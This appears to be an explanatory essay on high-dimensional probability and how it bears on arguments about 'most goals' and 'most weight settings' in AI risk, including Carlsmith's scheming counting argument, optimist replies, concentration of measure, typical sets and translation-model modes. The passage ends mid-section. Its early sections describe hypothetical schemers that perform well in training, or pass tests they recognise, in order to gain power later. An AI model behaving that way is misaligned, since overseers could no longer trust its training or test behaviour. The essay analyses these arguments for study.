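# High-dimensional probability in arguments about "most goals" and "most weight settings"

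## Arguments from "most goals" and "most weight settings"

High-dimensional probability is the branch of mathematics that studies random objects made up of many numbers. A large neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, is described by billions of numbers called weights, or parameters, which determine the output it gives for each input. Developers start with random weights and then train the network, usually with some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In SGD, a computer measures the network's errors on a small batch of examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces those errors, and repeats this many times.

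Nobody can yet reliably tell from an AI system's billions of weights what it will do in situations that weren't in its training, or what goal it has, if any. So people who argue about the risks of advanced AI often reason about all possible goals or weight settings. Pessimists argue that most of the goals a system might end up with are dangerous, while optimists argue that most of the weight settings that fit the training data also behave well on new data. Both arguments concern spaces with an enormous number of dimensions, where it is easy to be wrong about what "most" means and what a random member looks like.

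### Counting schemers

The fullest statement of the pessimistic argument is *Scheming AIs*, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023). Carlsmith asked whether advanced AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs, which he calls scheming. A schemer has to understand that it is in training, care about something beyond the "episode" (the period over which training rewards it), and expect that doing well now will help it get that thing. Hubinger (2022) had already argued in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that deceptive alignment, an older name for something close to scheming, is the default outcome of machine learning.

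Suppose that developers reward a system for collecting gold coins during an episode. It might score well because it wants gold coins, or because it wants something that always came along with gold coins in training, or because it wants the reward itself. It might also want as many paperclips as possible over all of time, and collect coins only because a system that scores well gets deployed with its goal intact. Staples would do as well as paperclips, and so would happiness. From cases like these Carlsmith builds what he calls the strict counting argument:

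1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any of a very wide range of long-term goals and still get high reward, provided that scheming is a good strategy for reaching them.
3. So there are "more" high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

The step from 3 to 4 turns a ratio of numbers into a ratio of probabilities. The natural justification assumes that SGD is equally likely to pick any model that gets high reward, and Carlsmith doubts that this is a good approximation. He compares this step to guessing where a man called Bob had dinner. Bob's town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if he much prefers Mexican food, that ratio is little help in guessing where he went.

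Counting goals also leaves out how strongly training selects among them. Factories build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not a car. Carlsmith imagines 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) schemer-like goals for each goal that is not schemer-like, then supposes that each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals. A hundred steps would be enough to cancel the imbalance, and a large training run may have more than a million. This shows that training could be selective enough to overcome the imbalance, but not that it would select against schemers. Every model in the count already gets high reward, so some other difference has to separate the schemers from the rest. Carlsmith's main candidate is the extra reasoning that a schemer must do, which he thinks could count against it.

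Because of these doubts he gives more weight to a looser version, the "hazy" counting argument:

1. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, if scheming is a good strategy.
2. So, without a strong account of why training would avoid schemers, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

In this argument, the claim that "more" goals lead to scheming is a reason to take scheming more seriously than far-fetched possibilities, but it doesn't determine how probable scheming is. Carlsmith would give less weight, for instance, to the possibility that a model plays along in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since that requires one peculiar goal. He admits that the hazy argument is informal and unprincipled. He estimates the probability of scheming, under the training conditions he describes, at about 25 per cent, based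 on judgment rather than a count. Still, when he sums up the reasons he has reviewed for expecting schemers, he finds that a good share of them rest on some kind of counting.

### The same kind of argument with a happier ending

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same kind of argument would prove, falsely, that neural networks memorize their training data and fail on everything else. They argue that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalize the way people want, and they put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

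Where might such a bias come from? A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit those examples in countless ways, some of which do badly on anything new. One explanation for why trained networks nevertheless tend to do well is about volume, and it gives the optimist an argument to set beside Carlsmith's:

1. Among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize as intended fill most of the volume.
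2. Training lands in a region with a probability roughly in proportion to its volume.
3. So training will probably produce a network that generalizes as intended.

Researchers call the first premise the volume hypothesis, stated recently by Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. The essay *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* describes a line of research with the same two-part structure, in which simple input-output rules occupy large volumes of weight space and standard training picks rules in proportion to their volume. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, state the hypothesis through a procedure called Guess & Check, which draws weight settings at random until one fits the training data. If the hypothesis holds, a network found this way should generalize well without gradient descent.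 They consider this an open question for wide and deep networks.

The optimist's and the pessimist's conclusions could both be true. Most weight settings that fit the training data could score well on held-out examples, and many of those could still be schemers, since a schemer that recognizes a test will do well on it. As Pakman and colleagues remark, a training set alone does not determine what counts as generalizing well, because that depends on which new cases one tests. To argue from high test scores to safety, an optimist has to address how the system would behave when it could get away with behaving differently.

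### Goals, weights and functions

The two arguments are also about different spaces. A space here is a set of possibilities, each treated as a point, and its dimension is how many numbers it takes to specify a point.

Goal space is the set of goals an AI system might have, under some chosen way of describing goals. One simple way is to list how much weight a goal gives to each feature of the world. If the features are human welfare, paperclips and forest, then (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) is a goal that is mostly about welfare, and (0, 1, 0) is a goal that is only about paperclips. These weights are not the weights inside a network. The space has one dimension for each feature, so a thousand features give a thousand-dimensional space. Describing goals as computer programs would give a different space, and a claim that is true of most goals in one space might well be false in the other.

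Parameter space is the set of all weight settings of a given network. For example, a small network might have two inputs, each 0 or 1, and three weights. It multiplies each input by its own weight, adds the two products and the third weight, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. With the weights (1, 1, −1.5), it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the weights (2, 2, −3) give the same outputs.

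Function space is the set of input-output behaviours a network could have. For two binary inputs, a behaviour is a truth table with four rows, one for each combination of inputs, and there are 16 such tables. The two weight settings just given are different points in parameter space but the same point in function space. The parameter-function map, which takes each weight setting to the behaviour it produces, is therefore many-to-one. It is also uneven, because this small network can produce 14 of the 16 tables but no setting of its weights produces the other two, "exactly one input is 1" and its opposite.

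Two of the 16 tables, "always 0" and "always 1", ignore their inputs, which is 12.5 per cent. But if we draw each of the three weights independently from the standard bell curve, the network ignores its inputs about 55 per cent of the time. So for the same network, most of the behaviours in the list respond to the input, but most randomly drawn weight settings produce a behaviour that doesn't.

### What "most" requires

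The 16 truth tables can at least be counted, but the points in a continuous space can't. There are infinitely many numbers both between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 10, and the rule "multiply by 9 and add 1" pairs them off with none left over, so by counting, neither interval has more numbers than the other. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that the space of possible goals seems infinite in a way that calls for "an actual measure", and that his "count" is a loose stand-in for one.

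A measure is a rule that gives each region of a space a size. Length is one measure on the number line, and by length the interval from 1 to 10 is nine times as big as the interval from 0 to 1. Probability under the standard bell curve is another, and by that measure the interval from 0 to 1 is bigger, because a draw falls there about 34 per cent of the time and between 1 and 10 only about 16 per cent. Both measures are legitimate, so the sentence "most numbers between 0 and 10 are above 1" is neither true nor false until somebody picks one.

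A measure is a probability distribution if it gives the whole space size 1. Ordinary length on the number line is not one, because the line's total length is infinite, so nobody can draw a number "uniformly" from the whole line. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) ran into a similar problem in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They set out to measure the region around a trained network in which its behaviour stays nearly the same, and found that some of these regions have infinite ordinary volume. For example, in a set of images of digits, some pixels are never used, so the weights attached to them can grow without limit without affecting the network's behaviour. They therefore measure with the distribution from which developers draw a network's starting weights, which keeps the size of every region finite.

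Computers store weights with limited precision, so the number of possible settings is finite and, as Carlsmith notes, one could literally count them. But anyone who counts them is implicitly choosing a measure. The standard 32-bit format spaces its numbers much more closely near zero, so about half of the positive numbers it can represent are smaller than 1. Counting settings in that format is therefore heavily biased towards small values, and engineers chose the format for reasons that have nothing to do with goals or safety.

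Density and mode are also easy to confuse with probability. Density is probability per unit of volume at a point. The standard bell curve has a density of about 0.40 at 0 and 0.24 at 1, but the probability of drawing exactly 0 is zero, because only regions have positive probability here. Density also depends on the coordinates. Converting lengths from metres to centimetres divides every density by 100 but leaves every probability unchanged, and stretching the coordinates unevenly can move the peak. The mode is the single point with the highest probability or density, which for the bell curve is 0. Treating the mode as a typical draw does little harm for a bell curve in one dimension, since draws cluster around the peak.

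### Three questions inside one word

Anyone who says that most goals are dangerous, or that most weight settings are fine, is answering three questions together:

- Where, under the chosen measure, does the probability lie?
- What are the points there like?
- Does the real process draw from that distribution?

Once the measure is fixed, where the probability lies is a mathematical question, often one with a provable answer, but what the points are like is a question about AI systems. Carlsmith's argument depends on whether a given goal would make scheming worthwhile, and he lists reasons why it might not: training might keep changing the goal despite the scheming, or future power might advance the goal too little to justify the effort. The optimist's argument depends on how a network that fits the data behaves on other inputs.

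Whether the real process draws from the distribution depends on how training works, so geometry alone cannot settle it. Scherlis and Belrose treat this question separately in their version of the volume hypothesis, which has one clause about the network (its design gives simple functions more volume) and another about the optimizer (it samples in a way that is sensitive to volume). Guess & Check satisfies the second clause by construction, while SGD may or may not. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues against pessimists that "random" has no meaning until one knows something about how the sampling works. In the discussion below the essay, its author gives a biological example. Of all the possible genomes that would yield a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishing fraction would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs without great difficulty. Counting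 still has some value as a starting guess, and the author grants that it provides some evidence, but the guess should give way quickly to anything known about the process.

People tend to get even the purely mathematical question of where the probability lies wrong, because they rely on a mental picture, usually of a disc or a ball with a thick middle and a thin rim. That picture is accurate enough in two or three dimensions. If a square shrinks about its centre until each side is 10 per cent shorter, it keeps 81 per cent of its area. A cube shrunk the same way keeps 73 per cent of its volume. In a thousand dimensions, the smaller cube keeps 0.9<sup>1000</sup> of the volume, or about 2 parts in 10<sup>46</sup>, so practically all of the volume lies in the rim.

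## How probability gathers in a thin shell

Multiplying every length in any d-dimensional shape by a factor r multiplies its volume by r<sup>d</sup>, because each of the d directions contributes one factor of r. A ball of radius 0.99 therefore has 0.99<sup>d</sup> of the volume of a ball of radius 1, and the remaining 1 − 0.99<sup>d</sup> of the larger ball's volume lies within 0.01 of its surface. That share is about 3 per cent in three dimensions, 63 per cent in a hundred and 99.996 per cent in a thousand.

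The layer that holds nearly all the volume also gets thinner as d grows. Vershynin's standard textbook *High-Dimensional Probability* (2025) includes an exercise to prove that over 99 per cent of a unit ball's volume lies within 5/d of its surface. The smaller ball inside that layer has (1 − 5/d)<sup>d</sup> of the volume, which is always below e<sup>−5</sup>, or about 0.7 per cent. In a million dimensions, the layer's thickness is five millionths of the radius.

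When a point is drawn uniformly from a ball, the density is the same everywhere, so the probability of landing in a region is proportional to its volume. Developers often draw a network's starting weights from a bell curve instead, which has its highest density at the centre. With many weights, these draws still gather in a thin shell away from the centre, because the region near the centre has so little volume.

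### The Gaussian shell

Suppose we draw d numbers independently from the standard bell curve, also called the standard Gaussian, and treat them as the coordinates of a point. Each number has mean 0 and variance 1. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is what "spread" means below.) The point's distance from the centre is its length, and by Pythagoras the squared length is the sum of the d squared coordinates. The typical length takes three steps to work out:

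1. Each squared coordinate averages 1, because the variance is 1. So the squared length averages d.
2. The fourth power of a coordinate averages 3, so each squared coordinate has a variance of 3 − 1 = 2. Variances of independent quantities add up, which gives the squared length a variance of 2d and a spread of √(2d).
3. A small change in a number near d changes its square root by that change divided by 2√d. So the length is about √d, with a spread of √(2d) / (2√d) = 1/√2, or about 0.7.

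The d cancels in the last step, so the shell's thickness doesn't depend on its radius. In a million dimensions the squared length is 1,000,000 give or take 1,414, and the length is 1,000 give or take 0.7.

| Dimensions | Average length | Spread | Spread as a share of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 76% |
| 10 | 3.08 | 0.70 | 23% |
| 100 | 9.98 | 0.71 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 100.00 | 0.71 | 0.7% |
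| 1,000,000 | 1,000.00 | 0.71 | 0.07% |

If developers drew a network's million weights this way, all but about 2 in 100,000 new networks would start between 997 and 1,003 units from the setting where every weight is zero.

The density still peaks at the centre. At a distance r it is e<sup>−r²/2</sup> times its central value, so at a distance of 10 it has fallen to about 2 × 10<sup>−22</sup> of that value. But in a hundred dimensions, the shell between distances 9.5 and 10.5 has about 10<sup>102</sup> times the volume of the central ball of radius 1. Probability is density times volume, added up over a region, and the shell's greater volume far outweighs its lower density. About half of all draws land in the shell, and about 2 in 10<sup>80</sup> land in the central ball.

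Probability gathers around one distance because, moving outwards, the surface area of the sphere grows while the density falls. In a hundred dimensions, going out by 1 per cent from a distance of 5 multiplies the area by 2.7 and the density by 0.78, so their product roughly doubles. From a distance of 20, the same 1 per cent step multiplies the area by 2.7 and the density by 0.018, so the product falls by 95 per cent. The two effects balance where r<sup>d−1</sup>e<sup>−r²/2</sup> is largest, at r = √(d − 1), which is 9.95 here.

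When d is large, almost all draws from a standard d-dimensional Gaussian lie near the surface of a sphere of radius √d. The centre is the mode, yet almost no draws fall near it. The idea of a typical set makes this contrast precise.

### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

Dividing a Gaussian draw by its length leaves only its direction, and every direction is equally likely. We can compare two such directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite.

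Since all directions are equally likely, we can rotate the space so that the first direction points along the first axis. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is then the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The first coordinate is also as likely to be negative as positive. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d.

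In three dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions has a spread of 0.58, so the two can easily be close together. In a hundred dimensions the spread is 0.1, so most angles are between 84 and 96 degrees. In a million dimensions it is 0.001, and a typical angle is within about 0.06 degrees of a right angle. The same applies to random goals if we treat each goal as a direction.

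Large deviations are even rarer than the spread alone may suggest. Vershynin proves that the cosine exceeds a given t with probability at most 2e<sup>−dt²/2</sup>. In 10,000 dimensions, at most 10,000 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another. But suppose we draw ten billion directions at random, which form about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> pairs. For each pair, the chance of a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1 is less than 8 in 10<sup>22</sup>, so the chance that this happens for any pair is less than 4 per cent. With a probability of over 96 per cent, then, all ten billion directions are within 6 degrees of perpendicular to one another.

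Two Gaussian draws are almost always nearly perpendicular, and each is about √d from the centre. The lines from the centre to the draws form two sides of a nearly right-angled triangle, so the draws are about √(2d) apart. In a million dimensions, that distance is 1,414 units, give or take 1.

### Concentration for smooth functions

Any quantity that depends smoothly on many independent numbers tends to take almost the same value on almost every draw. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. The length of a draw and its cosine with a fixed direction are two examples.

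The usual definition of "smoothly" is the Lipschitz condition. A function f, which assigns a number to each point, is L-Lipschitz if moving a distance s never changes its value by more than L × s. A point's distance from the centre is 1-Lipschitz, since moving 3 units cannot change it by more than 3. The largest coordinate is also 1-Lipschitz. The average of all the coordinates is (1/√d)-Lipschitz, because a move of length 1 changes the average most when every coordinate changes by the same amount, 1/√d, which is then also the change in the average.

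Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024), in *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere*, prove especially clean versions of two classic results. For a standard Gaussian draw X, in any number of dimensions,

P( |f(X) − M| ≥ t ) ≤ e<sup>−t²/(2L²)</sup>

and for a uniformly random point U on the surface of a sphere of radius 1, in three or more dimensions,

P( |f(U) − M| ≥ t ) ≤ e<sup>−dt²/(2L²)</sup>

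The left side of each line is the probability that f differs from M, its mean over all draws, by t or more. L is the Lipschitz constant of f, and d is the number of dimensions. On the sphere, L is defined using distances along the surface. The first result is the Gaussian concentration inequality, and the second is a form of Lévy's inequality.

The Gaussian bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. For any 1-Lipschitz function, a draw gives a value within 4 of the mean except about once in 3,000 times, whether there are ten dimensions or a million. In a million dimensions, two draws are about 1,414 apart, so the Lipschitz condition alone would let the function's values at them differ by up to that much. On the unit sphere in a million dimensions, a 1-Lipschitz function could vary by up to 3.14 from pole to pole, but it stays within 0.004 of its mean on all but about one point in 3,000.

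How useful the inequality is depends on the function. The first coordinate of a Gaussian draw is 1-Lipschitz, and the inequality correctly implies that it rarely differs from its mean of 0 by more than 4, but 4 is large compared with its standard deviation of 1. The length of the draw is around 1,000, so the same margin is tiny by comparison. High dimension makes a quantity predictable only when a few multiples of L are a small difference for that quantity.

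### Why half the space is close to almost all of it

The proof of Lévy's inequality starts from the question of how much of a sphere's surface can lie more than a distance t from a region that covers half of it.

Lévy showed that, among regions of a given area, round caps grow the least when extended in this way. This is an isoperimetric inequality, related to the fact that a circle has the shortest boundary for its area. So the worst case for a region covering half of the sphere is a hemisphere. Extending the hemisphere where the first coordinate is negative by a distance t leaves out only a cap around the opposite pole, where the first coordinate is larger than sin t. The first coordinate has a spread of only 1/√d, so this cap contains very little of the surface. Aubrun and colleagues show that the fraction is at most ½e<sup>−dt²/2</sup>. In a million dimensions, extending any half of the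 sphere by 0.3 degrees leaves out less than a millionth of it.

A version of Lévy's inequality, with the median in place of the mean, then follows in a few lines. Let m be the median of an L-Lipschitz function f, so that f is at most m on at least half of the sphere. At every point within a distance t of that half, f is at most m + Lt, and almost every point is that close. The same reasoning applied to the half where f is at least m shows that f is almost never below m − Lt. So nearly all values lie between m − Lt and m + Lt. When values are this tightly bunched, the mean is close to the median, although proving the clean bound around the mean takes more work.

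For Gaussian draws, the worst case is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. *Some deviation inequalities* recounts that Borell proved this using Lévy's result. *Concentration of Measure Techniques and Applications* (2015) outlines a proof of Gaussian concentration that needs no geometry. It starts with two identical copies of a draw, gradually makes them independent, and tracks the average of e<sup>s(f(first) − f(second))</sup> for some positive number s. The average starts at 1 because the copies are identical, and the Lipschitz condition limits how fast it can grow. If f were often far above its mean, the average would end up much larger than that limit allows.

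Suppose we colour every point of a million-dimensional space red or blue, in any pattern that makes a Gaussian draw equally likely to be either. By the neighbourhood result, all but at most 3 in 10 million draws have a blue point within 5 units, and the same is true of red. This is strange because two draws are typically about 1,414 units apart.

A very improbable region can still be close to almost every random draw. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, any region with a probability of one in a billion under a standard Gaussian distribution is within 12 units of all but a billionth of draws. If dangerous weight settings had only a billionth of the probability under such a distribution, a random draw would almost never be dangerous, but nearly every draw would have a dangerous setting within that distance.

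A region can be close to a typical draw and still be hard to hit by accident. For example, the region where the first coordinate is at least 6 has a probability of about one in a billion. It is about 6 units from a typical draw, and a process that pushes the first coordinate upwards gets there after moving that far. A move of 6 units in a random direction typically changes the first coordinate by only about 0.006, because random directions are nearly perpendicular to the first axis. A random move would have to be around 6,000 units long, six times the distance from the draw to the centre, to have a reasonable chance of reaching the region. Whether a search finds a small region nearby therefore depends on whether something steers it there, which we can't infer from the region's volume.

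### What the results need

None of this follows from a large number of dimensions alone. The main requirements are these:

- **Many parts that matter.** Listing a million coordinates is not enough if the quantity of interest depends on only one of them.
- **Little dependence between the parts.** Suppose we draw a million Gaussian coordinates and then toss a coin to decide whether to triple them all. The length is now about 1,000 half the time and about 3,000 the other half, so there are two shells, and the average length of 2,000 is one that practically never occurs.
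- **No dominant part.** If one coordinate has a spread of 1,000 and the other 999,999 have a spread of 1, that single coordinate contributes as much to the average squared length as all the others together. The squared length then varies, relative to its average, as much as it would in an ordinary Gaussian with only four dimensions.
- **A smooth quantity.** Whether the first coordinate is positive is a yes-or-no property that changes abruptly at a boundary, and its probability stays at 50 per cent in any dimension.
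- **Tails that are thin enough.** Extreme values of a single coordinate have to be rare.

The coordinates don't have to follow a bell curve. In *Thin-shell bounds via parallel coupling*, Klartag and Lehec (2025) note that for independent, identically distributed coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of the squared length is d(k − 1), where k is the average fourth power of a coordinate. Taking square roots as before gives the length a spread of about ½√(k − 1). For the Gaussian, k is 3 and the spread is 0.7. For numbers drawn uniformly between −√3 and √3, k is 1.8 and the spread is 0.45. If every coordinate is either 1 or −1, then k is 1 and every draw has length exactly √d.

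The coordinates don't have to be independent for the length to concentrate in a thin shell. Klartag and Lehec prove that the shell has a bounded thickness for every log-concave distribution, once it is rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. Every Gaussian is log-concave, and so is the uniform distribution on any convex region, meaning a region that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The rescaling removes correlations between coordinates, but they can still depend on one another in complicated ways. *Digesting the proof of the sharp thin-shell inequality* (Chen and Klartag, 2026) gives the best possible bound on the variance of the squared length, 8d, with a proof that the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro found in response to Chen's prompts. The spread of the length is therefore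 at most √8, or about 2.8, in any dimension.

In October 2026, Song and Zhang proved the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture, open since 1995, in *An O(1) Bound for the KLS Constant*. *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture* (2026) also proves it. The result extends the guarantee from length to every Lipschitz function. For the same rescaled log-concave distributions, the variance of an L-Lipschitz function is at most a fixed constant times L², however many dimensions there are.

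This very broad class leaves out some sets that matter for arguments about AI. The weight settings that fit a network's training data generally do not form a convex region. Swapping two of the network's internal units, along with all their connections, gives another setting that fits equally well, but a setting halfway between the original and the swapped one often doesn't fit. These theorems therefore do not guarantee that a uniform distribution over the settings that fit will concentrate.

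Heavy tails can prevent a thin shell from forming even when the coordinates are independent and follow the same distribution. The Cauchy distribution looks much like a bell curve near its centre, but its extreme values are so common that it has no finite variance. If we draw vectors with a million Cauchy coordinates, their median length is about 1.2 million, but one vector in ten is shorter than about 490,000 and one in ten is longer than about 6.3 million. Adding dimensions doesn't produce a shell, because these lengths all grow in proportion to d and the ratios between them stay the same. The length depends mostly on a few enormous coordinates, and on average the sum of all million squares is only about twice its largest term.

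## Typical sets, and why the most probable point is atypical

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and we toss it 1,000 times. The most probable sequence is all heads, because changing any tail to a head makes a sequence nine times as probable. Yet the probability of all heads is only 0.9<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1.7 × 10<sup>−46</sup>, so in practice it never happens. The number of heads averages 900, with a standard deviation of 9.5, and is between 870 and 930 more than 99.8 per cent of the time.

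A particular sequence with exactly 900 heads has a probability of 0.9<sup>900</sup> × 0.1<sup>100</sup>, or about 7 × 10<sup>−142</sup>. The all-heads sequence is about 3 × 10<sup>95</sup> times as probable. But there are about 6 × 10<sup>139</sup> sequences with 900 heads, so together they have a probability of about 4 per cent, and the sequences with 899 heads and those with 901 each have almost the same total probability. The most probable sequence rarely occurs because the less probable alternatives are far more numerous, which is also why Gaussian draws rarely fall near the centre.

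If we count every sequence equally, most of the 2<sup>1000</sup> possible sequences have about 500 heads, but this coin practically never produces one of them. The most probable sequence has 1,000 heads, and most of the sequences the coin produces have about 900.

### The equipartition property

In 1948 Claude Shannon showed that the coin is an instance of a general rule, which is easiest to state with logarithms. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log<sub>2</sub> p, measured in bits. For this coin, a head has a surprise of 0.152 bits and a tail 3.322 bits. The entropy, H, is the average surprise, 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per toss.

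Now take n independent draws X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>n</sub> from any one distribution with a finite entropy:

1. The draws are independent, so the probability of the whole sequence is the product of the separate probabilities. Its surprise is therefore the sum of the separate surprises.
2. Dividing by n gives the surprise per draw, which is an average of n independent quantities that each have mean H.
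3. By the law of large numbers, such an average is almost certain to be close to its mean when n is large.

So for any tolerance ε above zero, however small,

P( |−(1/n) log<sub>2</sub> p(X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>n</sub>) − H| ≤ ε ) → 1 as n grows.

This is the asymptotic equipartition property. The typical set consists of the sequences that meet the condition inside the brackets, meaning that their surprise per draw is within ε of the entropy. Each has a probability of roughly 2<sup>−nH</sup>, and together they have nearly all the probability, so there are roughly 2<sup>nH</sup> of them. For 1,000 tosses of the coin, that is about 2<sup>469</sup>, or 10<sup>141</sup>, which is only about one in 10<sup>160</sup> of all possible sequences.

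Typical runs are only roughly equally probable. The total surprise of a run averages 469 bits with a standard deviation of 30 bits, so the probabilities of two ordinary runs can easily differ by a factor of a billion (2<sup>30</sup>). "Equipartition" means that typical runs have nearly equal surprise per toss, and the approximation improves as the sequence gets longer.

The mode has the smallest surprise of any sequence, and the entropy is the average surprise, so the mode's surprise is below the entropy unless all possible outcomes are equally probable. The mode here, all heads, has a surprise of 152 bits. That is 317 bits, or more than ten standard deviations, below the average, so all heads is too probable to be typical in Shannon's sense. The gap grows in proportion to n, while the standard deviation grows only as √n.

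Each word in a text depends on the words before it, so the words are not independent draws, but related results hold. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) recounts a theorem by Bell and colleagues about text that a language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As the text gets longer, its surprise per token approaches the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions along that particular text. This average can differ between texts, so they need not all be about equally probable. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) estimated the entropy per token of 925 human-written short stories posted on Reddit and found that the estimates varied less as the stories got longer.

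For continuous quantities, density replaces probability and volume replaces counting. With d independent coordinates from the same distribution, the average of −log<sub>2</sub> density per coordinate approaches a constant h, the differential entropy, as d grows, and the typical set has a volume of roughly 2<sup>dh</sup>. For a standard Gaussian, the density depends only on the distance from the centre, so the typical set is the thin shell at radius √d. Unlike discrete entropy, differential entropy can be negative and depends on the units, so switching from metres to centimetres adds 6.6 bits to it.

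### What survives a change of coordinates

Suppose we draw x from the standard bell curve but record y = e<sup>x</sup>. The density of x peaks at 0, which corresponds to y = 1. The density of y peaks at about 0.37, which corresponds to x = −1. So which draw is the mode depends on whether we use x or y, but the probability of a given set of draws is the same either way. For example, x is between −2 and 2 in 95 per cent of draws, and in exactly those draws y is between 0.14 and 7.4.

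In general, a change of coordinates divides the density at each point by the factor by which it stretches volume near that point. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, work out how much this can alter a density. For a three-dimensional Gaussian, they replace the usual coordinates with a distance from the centre and two angles, and the density then peaks in the shell instead of at the centre.

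They also prove that, for a density that is positive everywhere on a convex region, stretching a single coordinate can give every point almost any density, so any point can become the mode. Another change of coordinates spreads the draws evenly over a cube, where every point has the same density and is therefore typical by the density definition. The typical set therefore also depends on the coordinates, although every region keeps its probability when they change.

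The ratio of two densities at the same point also stays the same under a change of coordinates, because the stretching factor cancels. The mode of a single density can change, so "the most probable weight setting" has no definite meaning for continuous weights until someone chooses the coordinates.

Discrete outcomes such as coin sequences can't be stretched, and relabelling them doesn't change which is most probable, but grouping them can. If we record only the number of heads, the most probable number is 900, which is typical. Le Lan and Dinh point out that how we divide text into tokens can have a similar effect on language models.

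### Translations with no words

Machine translation gave researchers a practical reason to care about the mode. The neural translation systems of the late 2010s assigned a probability to every possible output by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens, and developers usually tried to output the most probable translation. They couldn't check every candidate, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 20-token outputs than there are atoms in the observable universe. They used beam search, which extends a few promising partial translations one token at a time and drops the rest.

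Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to identify the true mode. Each further token lowers a translation's probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation once it was less probable than the best complete one yet found. They used it to translate 2,169 English news sentences into German. The most probable translation was the empty string for 51.8 per cent of them. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation out of 100, was 30.3 with beam search and 2.1 with exact search. Beam search had produced good translations partly because it missed the mode for 57.7 per cent of the sentences.

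A larger model did better, but it still gave the empty string the highest probability for 25.8 per cent of sentences. The smaller model did so for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. Excluding very short outputs from the search didn't help much, because many of the most probable outputs were then only slightly longer than the minimum. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the models themselves were at fault.

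A translation model can give an empty output a higher probability than a good translation. If each token of a good 40-token translation has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of 0.7<sup>40</sup>, or about 6 in 10 million. An empty output consists of a single end-of-sentence token, so it is more probable than the translation if the model gives that token a probability of one in a million as the first token. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) found that label smoothing, a training technique that lowers the probability of each correct token by about five percentage points, made the problem worse. In the example, going from 0.7 to 0.65 makes the whole translation about 20 times less probable. Without label smoothing, the human translation was generally more probable than the empty one.

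Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, put more of the blame on the search for the mode. They trained systems to translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali, without label smoothing, and sampled 1,000 translations of each test sentence from the model's own probabilities. On sentences similar to the training data, the distinct translations in these samples covered on average between 16.4 and 57.8 per cent of the total probability, depending on the languages. On less familiar Sinhala and Nepali material, they covered less than 1 per cent. The empty string could well be the mode, but it was rarely drawn. It appeared at least once for between 7.2 and 29.1 per cent of the familiar sentences, and in those cases only about 1.2 times in 1,000 draws.

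The random draws also matched human translations in length and word choice better than beam search did. The models' typical output was about the right length, but a critic who judged them by their modes would have concluded that they had learned to write far too little.

However, the mode's low probability doesn't explain why it was so bad. A model could spread its probability almost evenly over a billion good translations, and the most probable one would still be good, even though its probability was negligible. Explaining the empty strings also requires a flaw that gives a bad output more probability than any single good one. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that the modes were poor, but examines what makes them poor and whether searching for probable outputs can still be useful.

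Typical draws were not the best translations either. On the less familiar test data, single draws averaged 22.4 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to human translations, compared with 28.6 for beam search. Eikema and Aziz reached 28.8 by making 30 draws and choosing the one most similar, on average, to the others. How to choose an output is still an open question for today's language models. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) accepts that ordinary sampling already draws from the typical set, yet proposes a method that steers generation towards it, and calls this a paradox.

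### Image models and the house numbers

Some generative models of images can calculate a density for any picture. Researchers had hoped to detect unfamiliar inputs by rejecting pictures with a low density. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea with Glow, a model that converts images to Gaussian noise by reversible steps, so the density can be calculated exactly. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

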